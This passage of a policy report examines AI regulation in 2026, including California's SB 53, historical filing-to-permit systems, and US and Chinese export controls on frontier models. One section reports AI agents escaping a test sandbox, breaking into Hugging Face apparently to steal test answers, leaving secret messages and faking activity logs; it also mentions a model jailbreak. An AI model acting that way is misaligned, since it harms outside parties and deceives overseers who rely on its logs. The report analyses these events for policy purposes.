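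California's response is to rely on outside testers, and it adopted standards for verifiers in September 2026 for that purpose. Outside testing could work for a release limit, but the state would still need a few officials of its own who could tell a good test from a poor one, particularly if the companies pay the testers.

### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 was the only one of the three reporting laws in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. KQED's *How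 OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

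Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody reported one here. That leaves the fourth kind, deception of the developer, and Arnold and Llerena examined each part of its definition in July:

- **Deception.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but it was not yet clear that they had tried to hide what they were doing.
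- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** This was arguably true, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment. KQED's statement that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test therefore goes too far.
- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** They thought this was the hardest part to satisfy, since the attack caused limited financial harm and was a long way from mass injury.

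In late August, after the hearing and after Snow had given his view, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception. It would still be hard to show the increase in catastrophic risk, so the office may well have been right about the law. But a company has to know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether it must report it, which defeats much of the purpose of requiring reports.

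The RAISE bill of June 2025 would have fitted the Hugging Face incident better. It covered a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The incident matches both descriptions, although OpenAI could still have disputed the evidence of risk.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. Its shutdown requirement, at least, might not have helped, because a company can't shut down an attack it hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes OpenAI's account that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

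Even with a report under SB 53, the state would have learned little about the attack. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The most detailed account came from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. Their investigation covered 18 days, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

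Nobody outside government can say how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals from 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She may have been too pessimistic, since developers would have nothing to report if no incident met the definition.

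California Attorney General Bonta has not publicly announced any penalty under SB 53 and has used older powers instead. His office said in September that it was investigating the break-in, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

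The complaint's opening page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing endangered people who rely on internet-connected computers. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

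The civil penalties are small here too, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties for 80 losses of control would total $400,000. The court could instead count violations by, for example, the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

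The request for a court order matters more. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its testing environments. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that a judge could require such safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Such an order would restrict how a company develops models before anyone outside can use them, which no state AI law does.

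This supports the view that states have latent capacity, but the capacity comes from general consumer and nuisance laws, which California had long before SB 53. Enforcing those laws is also slow and applies to one defendant at a time. The state had to wait for an attack to happen, and four months later it was still asking OpenAI for basic facts.

### Whether mild laws displace stricter ones

Some critics think the reporting laws make a limit less likely. A governor who has signed an AI safety law can say he has dealt with the problem, and companies can accept a few reporting requirements in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. The industry's reactions are consistent with this. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Anthropic openly supported SB 53 and that, when Newsom signed it, Meta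 described it as a constructive step and OpenAI was encouraged that it might fit with future federal rules. Some trade groups still opposed SB 53, so companies did not all see it as an easy way to avoid stricter rules.

New York offers better evidence of displacement. Its legislature had passed a release ban before California adopted SB 53. Hochul then signed the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. Without SB 53, she would have had no milder law ready to copy, though she might have vetoed the whole bill. Newsom's office has also used SB 53 to defend his veto of SB 1047. After the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local asked about the veto, and a spokeswoman replied that the question ignored SB 53, which he had signed since.

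Supporters of the reporting laws expect them to build demand for further regulation. An agency that receives thin reports has a reason to ask for better ones, and auditors have a commercial interest in wider audit duties. An obvious gap in a law gives legislators something specific to fix. In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had once opposed the law. In his September order, Newsom then proposed adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face incident to the definition that had excluded them.

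The break-in probably did more to cause this than the reporting law. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it themselves, and several similar incidents at other companies followed. But SB 53 gave legislators a text to amend and a public example of its failure, so they did not have to argue from hypothetical harms as Wiener did in 2024. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. If so, the compromise delayed stricter rules but did not prevent them.

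If California's legislature takes up the November recommendations, it will be a clearer test of what AI companies would accept. Better incident reports would be a small step for the companies that already support SB 53. A state power to shut down their models would be close to what OpenAI and Meta fought in SB 1047. OpenAI's request for a stronger reporting law doesn't show that it would accept that power now.

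## When filing systems became permit systems, and when they did not

Critics of the US state AI laws expect mild reporting rules to take the place of stricter ones, while supporters expect them to lead to stricter ones. Governments have run comparable systems for drugs, chemicals, video games, pollution and company mergers, some for most of a century. These cases show how a duty to inform a regulator can become a duty to get its consent, and how long that can take, though they don't settle the argument.

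The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish several kinds of slow institutional change in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010). Layering adds new rules to old ones that stay in force. Conversion puts old rules to a new use without rewriting them. They expect layering where defenders of the existing rules can block their replacement and officials have little room to reinterpret them, and conversion where those defenders are weak and officials have wide discretion. If they are right, American legislatures will add to their AI laws piece by piece, while the CAC will find new uses for the rules it has.

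### Drugs, 1938 to 1962

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without consulting any federal agency. A bill to change this had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Then Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, killed 107 people, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). The 1938 act required a company to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with evidence that its drug was safe.

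An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the agency postponed that date, to day 180 at the latest. *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, sets out this timetable. An application could therefore take effect without any action by the agency, but the government could refuse it after a hearing.

In practice, the FDA had a simpler way to keep an application from taking effect. Under its own regulations, an incomplete application did not count as filed, so the sixty days never started. The makers of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer drug, applied on 15 April 1954, and 40 days later the FDA told them by letter that two things were missing. They later argued that the application had taken effect automatically. The Seventh Circuit disagreed and called the regulation a reasonable way to keep the sixty days from running.

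*Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, by Smith, who ran the FDA's new drug branch, reports that the branch had received 10,350 applications by the end of January 1956. Of these, 7,365 had taken effect, about 1,800 were incomplete, and companies had withdrawn some 500 more, usually after the agency objected to their safety evidence. Smith described the process as granting permission, six years before Congress made permission a requirement. An FDA historian wrote that inaction by the agency would only "theoretically" have led to approval.

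This was conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, since officials turned a rule about complete paperwork into a way of withholding consent.

The system was strong enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, found the manufacturer's safety data incomplete and resisted the company's pressure, as Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago*. In Europe the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

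It was much weaker on drugs not yet on sale. The 1938 act exempted drugs supplied for research, and companies routinely sent new medicines to doctors to try on patients. By 1962 about 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The thalidomide disaster sped up the 1962 law, but officials and legislators had already prepared the reform. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks the common description of the law as a response to the disaster gives too little credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review of his history of the agency, describes how the FDA had helped draft a reform bill, which was foundering. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee then leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. The article appeared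 in July 1962, and the bill became law on 10 October.

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* banned the sale of a new drug without an approval in effect. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, and officials could demand animal tests before anyone tried a drug on people. The amendments also required the FDA to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

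The FDA approved fewer new drugs under the stricter system. Its yearly counts show an average of about 21 drugs with a new active ingredient in 1957–61 and about 14 in 1963–67. Total approvals had been falling since 1957, so the new law probably explains only part of the decline.

### Chemicals, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could start production. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, from Toxic-Free Future, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, acknowledges that the EPA blocked or restricted some new chemicals every year, although it let most of them through.

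The EPA had much more trouble with chemicals already on the market. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and a federal appeals court struck most of it down in 1991. The act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate rule, and the court found that the agency had not properly compared a ban with milder options such as warning labels. *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020) reports that the EPA did not complete another rule restricting an existing chemical under the same section until 2019. The agency still had the legal power to ban substances during that time, but the court had made it very hard to use.

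*Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) reports that members of Congress introduced at least one bill to amend the act in every Congress from 2005 onwards. One passed in 2016, by 403 votes to 12 in the House. No single disaster preceded it. The main chemical industry association supported the bill, partly because it offered companies more certainty. McLean describes the bill's restrictions on separate state rules as one of the major compromises behind its passage. AI companies that want one national rulebook could accept a similar bargain of stricter federal review in exchange for fewer state laws.

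Since 2016 the EPA has had to review every notice and reach a finding before production can start. It has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more. If it finds that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical. It must also impose restrictions if it has too little information to judge, whereas under the old act a company could benefit from that lack of information. A similar rule would matter a great deal for frontier AI, because nobody can yet test reliably for some of the most serious dangers.

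The EPA had handled notices for forty years but still found the change hard. The new law restarted the 90-day clock for notices already under review, according to the EPA's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). That October, the EPA (2016) was redesigning its review process because each notice now needed a documented decision. The agency did not issue a rule aligning its procedures with the act until December 2024 (EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). McLean was not surprised by the difficulty. An agency can let a deadline pass without giving written reasons, but it may have to defend an approval in court.

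### Video games in China

Chinese law already required companies to get approval before publishing a video game, so this case is about how officials used an existing permit system. The approvals began as content control, like those for books, and in 2018 a regulator under the Communist Party's propaganda department took them over.

From spring to late December 2018 the authorities approved no new games. The government was reorganising its media regulators, which may explain some of the delay. But in August eight departments published a plan to reduce short-sightedness in children, and it called for limits on the number of new online games. Officials stopped approving games again from late July 2021 until April 2022. Neither freeze required a new law, because a regulator that issues permits can stop an activity by not issuing them. Existing games, including the most popular ones, stayed online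 during both freezes.

A separate identity system allowed the government to limit playing time. Game companies had had to identify minors since 2007, but children easily got round the checks. In November 2019 the regulator limited minors to 90 minutes of play on an ordinary day. By June 2021 companies had to connect their games to a national system that checked players' names and identity numbers. On 30 August 2021 the regulator announced that, from 1 September, minors could play for only one hour in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

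It could impose the new limit in two days because the identity checks were already running. This is a clear example of latent capacity, and also of conversion, because officials pursued public health aims through a licensing system designed to control content.

It is less clear how well the limits worked. Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied about seven billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 rule and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data covered players of all ages, which could have hidden a change among children. Still, a government may be able to announce a limit in two days but need much longer to enforce it.

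### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to report every year how much of certain chemicals they released the year before. The EPA publishes the figures, but the inventory gives it no power to refuse permission for a release.

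Forty years later it is still a disclosure rule, though its scope has grown. Congress added questions about recycling and waste reduction in 1990, and the EPA later brought in power stations and mines and lowered the reporting threshold for some of the most persistent chemicals. None of these changes added a permit requirement.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, which supporters of disclosure often cite as a success. Some of the fall probably came from publicity. In a 1997 study, Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose share prices dropped most when the figures were published later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. But other pollution laws also became stricter in those years, and companies calculated many of the figures themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's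 air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions companies had reported.

Congress did limit many of the same chemicals through a different law, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which set emission standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants. The inventory's early figures helped build support for the amendments. A disclosure rule that never becomes a limit can therefore still help bring one about in another law.

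### Mergers

Since 1914, American law has prohibited mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but for decades companies could merge without warning the government. Officials often sued after the companies had combined, when it was difficult to separate them. El Paso Natural Gas, for example, bought a rival pipeline company in 1957 and did not give it up until 1974.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to notify the government of large mergers in advance and then wait, in most cases for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, and a company that completes a merger early pays a daily fine. The Act did not change which mergers were illegal, and the government still has to persuade a judge to stop a merger.

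The law thus made an old power usable by adding notice and a delay. It also left officials time to concentrate on difficult cases. In the 2023 financial year, they received about 1,800 notifications and asked for more documents in 37 of them, about 2%.

### What separates the cases

| | Initial duty | Power to object | Reason for change | Time taken | Later additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Application; sale allowed after 60 days | Yes, after a hearing | Thalidomide, with a bill already drafted | 24 years | Approval, proof of effectiveness, rules for trials |
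| US chemicals | Notice 90 days before manufacture | Yes | Weak powers, a long campaign, industry support | 40 years | An EPA finding on every notice |
| Chinese games | Approval before publication | Yes | Concern about children's health; reorganisation | Months for a freeze, two days for a time limit | Limits on playing time |
| US toxic releases | Yearly report after the fact | No | Pressure for more information | No permit after 40 years | More chemicals, industries and questions |
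| US mergers | None until 1976 | Yes, in court | Lawsuits that came too late | 62 years from the original ban | Notice and a waiting period |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether officials had the power to object. They had it from the start in every system that came to restrict products or mergers, but the Toxics Release Inventory never included it. Timing matters almost as much, because officials can do little by objecting to something that has already happened. The merger law therefore needed advance notice and a waiting period.

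Public disasters explain the change less well. Thalidomide helped the drug bill pass Congress in under three months, after years of slow progress. But chemicals law changed without a comparable event, and the deaths at Bhopal led only to a disclosure rule. A disaster seems to help most when someone has already drafted a stricter law and is waiting for a chance to pass it.

Expertise doesn't explain the outcome either, because the EPA ran both the chemicals programme, which became a permit system, and the Toxics Release Inventory, which didn't. Expertise matters more for how well a permit system works. Kelsey could resist the makers of thalidomide because she understood their data. Chinese officials didn't need technical expertise to freeze game approvals or count the hours children played, but they would need it to decide whether a model could attack a power grid.

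The American cases also suggest that formal change is slow. A regulator's silence counted as consent for 24 years for drugs and 40 for chemicals. Officials changed their practice much sooner, as the FDA did when it refused to file incomplete applications. If governments wanted to restrain frontier AI within weeks, as they might during a negotiation between rivals, they would have to rely on this kind of discretion or on an existing permit system.

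This analysis rests on five cases, which are not a random sample. Historians have more reason to write about filing systems that became permit systems than about those that never changed. The share that become permit systems is therefore unknown, but it is probably much lower than these cases suggest.

Since 1994, companies have had to notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a dietary supplement with a new ingredient. This rule looks a lot like the 1938 drug rule, and the same agency runs it, but after more than thirty years it still only requires companies to notify. Requiring a filing before sale and having an expert regulator are evidently not enough to turn a filing system into a permit system.

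Permit systems can also become filing systems. In 2016 China loosened control over most new foreign-owned businesses by replacing government approval with a *bei'an* filing, the same kind of procedure it now uses for chatbots.

### Where the AI systems fit

China's generative AI filing most resembles American drug regulation between 1938 and 1962. In both, officials delay a product by not accepting the paperwork until they are satisfied. The resemblance supports the view that the CAC can already keep a model off the Chinese market.

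The FDA could not properly control experimental drugs until Congress changed the law, and thousands of patients took thalidomide before then. China's rules have a similar gap because they exempt research and internal use. The CAC also lacks the express power of refusal that the FDA had over drugs, though few Chinese companies would defy the CAC.

The video game case is a good guide to how quickly Beijing might act. It shows that Chinese regulators will use a content licence for purposes quite different from controlling content, and can stop new releases for months without a new law. MOFCOM's interim registration of AI models going abroad may be an even closer parallel, because the ministry can already license technology exports.

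SB 53 is most like the Toxics Release Inventory. Both rely mainly on companies' own accounts and use publicity to influence their behaviour, and neither lets officials refuse anything. SB 53 goes further by requiring companies to keep the promises in their safety frameworks. If it develops the same way as the inventory, California will ask for more and better information, and any limit will come from a separate act. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are also valuable because factories' reports have differed from the EPA's air monitor readings.

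New York's RAISE Act is slightly closer to the chemicals law of 1976, because large developers must register. But even if New York's new office also required notice of large training runs, it would lack the waiting period and the power to object that the EPA had.

States could take a more modest step towards a limit by borrowing from the merger law and requiring developers to notify them 30 days before releasing a frontier model or using it extensively in-house. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws only after its agents had attacked another company. With advance notice, he could ask a judge to intervene before a model was released or used extensively. The judge would have less guidance than in a merger case, because merger law defines which mergers are illegal and no state law yet defines which models are too dangerous to release.

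## What Washington and Beijing used to restrict models in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both used existing export-control law to restrict frontier AI models. This is the closest thing so far to a test of latent capacity. In June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone the same evening. In October MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, began registering exports of advanced AI technology and proposed requiring licences for them. The CAC's filing system and the US state reporting laws played no visible part.

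### From an invitation to an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and then decided not to release it to the public. The company said the model had found vulnerabilities in every operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it to about 20 trusted organisations, and later to 150, so that they could secure their own systems first (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*).

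President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified cyber benchmark and design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a covered model early.

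Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Ropes & Gray still considered the mechanisms created by the order significant. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the benchmark and the review window as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Section 3(c) also leaves the government free to use its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

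Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group of customers. Before the launch, Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and private groups. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

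On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever located (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees there.

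The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

The government and Anthropic gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but officials offered no public evidence that it was more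 serious.

After more than two weeks of talks, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with new safeguards. Mythos 5 had come back a few days earlier for approved American organisations, and a week later it was still available only to some of them.

### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, uses these notices to tell a single company in writing that it now needs a licence for something. BIS can send them confidentially, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The procedure was routine, although its target was new. Just Security reports that the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China.

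The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

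The weakest part of the government's legal case is that both grounds require an export. Customers use Fable 5 by sending text to Anthropic's servers and reading the reply, and the model's weights never leave the company. Other experts told Reuters that export regulations don't control this kind of remote access. BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing in earlier guidance, saying that renting out computing power fell outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

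In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public notice process before it treated the models as an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

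Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department withdrew the requirement before anyone had settled these questions. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not meet that standard.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still under the licence requirement, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed. It limited the model to a preview for trusted partners on 26 June, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Hogue-Spears.

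The official was right about the law, because the executive order had created only a voluntary framework and its 60 days had not yet run out. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, whether or not anyone threatened it. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The CAC's generative AI filing similarly came to work like a permit.

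The delay lasted 13 days and affected only the release. OpenAI could continue to use GPT-5.6 in-house and to train its successor.

### A compute permit for Chinese companies abroad

The American measure closest to a compute limit is a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November and applies to foreign companies. Chinese developers can't freely import Nvidia's best chips, so some rent them in data centres in other countries. The rule restricts these rentals.

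Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that share workloads count as one.

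The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, which perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the largest for any released Chinese model, would take about two years, and a run of 10^26 would take more than ten. Any Chinese company that wants to train a flagship model on American chips abroad will therefore need a permit. The rule limits computing capacity rather than total operations, which makes it easier to enforce, because a data centre's owner knows how many chips a customer has rented but may not know how long a training run will last.

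The rule also applies when somebody else uses the computing power to train models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must presume that the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

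BIS appears to have stretched its legal authority here too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over rented computing. Congress had not passed the bill, so BIS attached conditions to the chips. The foreign owner of an American chip now needs permission to start using it to serve a restricted company above the threshold, even if the chip left the United States legally years ago. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect three days after BIS released it, and the public can comment until January 2027.

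Data centres that already provide such services need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA (2026). The effects began before that deadline. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad, people familiar with its plans told Reuters. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also cites reports that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia, and that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries.

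American companies have also caused some of the delay by getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. This had already delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and the new rule may delay it further, into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that barriers to distillation slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

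The rule may also become less effective over time. Chan thinks the restrictions could push Chinese AI companies towards domestic chips, making them less vulnerable to foreign controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 a critical year for learning whether systems built on those chips can sustain long training runs.

### Announcement 48

Beijing took longer to act. By early July 2026, MOFCOM had spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed three levels of control for open-source AI. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. The government would bar the most sensitive models from public release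 or keep them inside China.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which has existed since 2001. The catalogue's legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology trade, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). In 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

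The draft bans some exports outright, including technology that uses AI to write malicious code or hide it from security software, if the technology meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says the ban also covers the ability to escape from sandboxes and to self-replicate.

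Frontier models fall into the restricted category, so a company could export them with a licence. The controls would cover the weights, the source code, the architecture and some training methods of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations

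The first test uses the same number as Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53, and MOFCOM said it had referred to international practice. No Chinese model released by 20 October had met it, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The four that had met the second were Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. The third test is very broad. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and it counts results on usage, training efficiency and safety as well as overall performance, so a company could apparently need a licence because its model scored well on safety.

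The licences are still only a proposal. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed amendments. But the announcement also created a registration system that took effect immediately and will last until the final catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they sell one of the listed technologies abroad, license it for use there, or let its owner come under foreign control, and MOFCOM can require registration in other cases. Deals that were already under way on 16 October must also be registered.

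ChinaTalk found no precedent for the registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks MOFCOM wants better data before deciding what to license. The registration form covers the recipient, the intended use and any export made without a contract. The last item may be meant to capture open-weight releases. In late November, Akin still considered it unsettled which activities companies must register.

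### A model with two trillion parameters

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a model with two trillion parameters, of which only 50 billion are active for any given token. The company trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Using C ≈ 6ND, with the active parameters as N, the training compute is:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is about an eighth of the first test's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the model does not meet that test. With the same design, the company would need to train on about 333 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The second test counts all parameters, active or not, and the model's two trillion meet it exactly. If all of them were active, training on the same data would take 4.8 × 10^26 operations, and the model would meet both tests.

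Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would meet neither, although it took about three times as much computation as the Hangzhou model. It has a fifth as many parameters but uses all of them for every token. The parameter test therefore suits a country whose developers are short of chips and build large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The test is also easy to avoid, because the Hangzhou company could build its next model with 1.9 trillion parameters. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on a 750-billion-parameter model, and claimed it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true, only the top-ten test could bring GLM-5.4 under the controls.

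How strictly the draft treats the Hangzhou model depends on how the company offers it to foreigners. MOFCOM explained some of this when it issued the draft, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or online service | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
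| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells itself to a foreign buyer | Ordinary licence |

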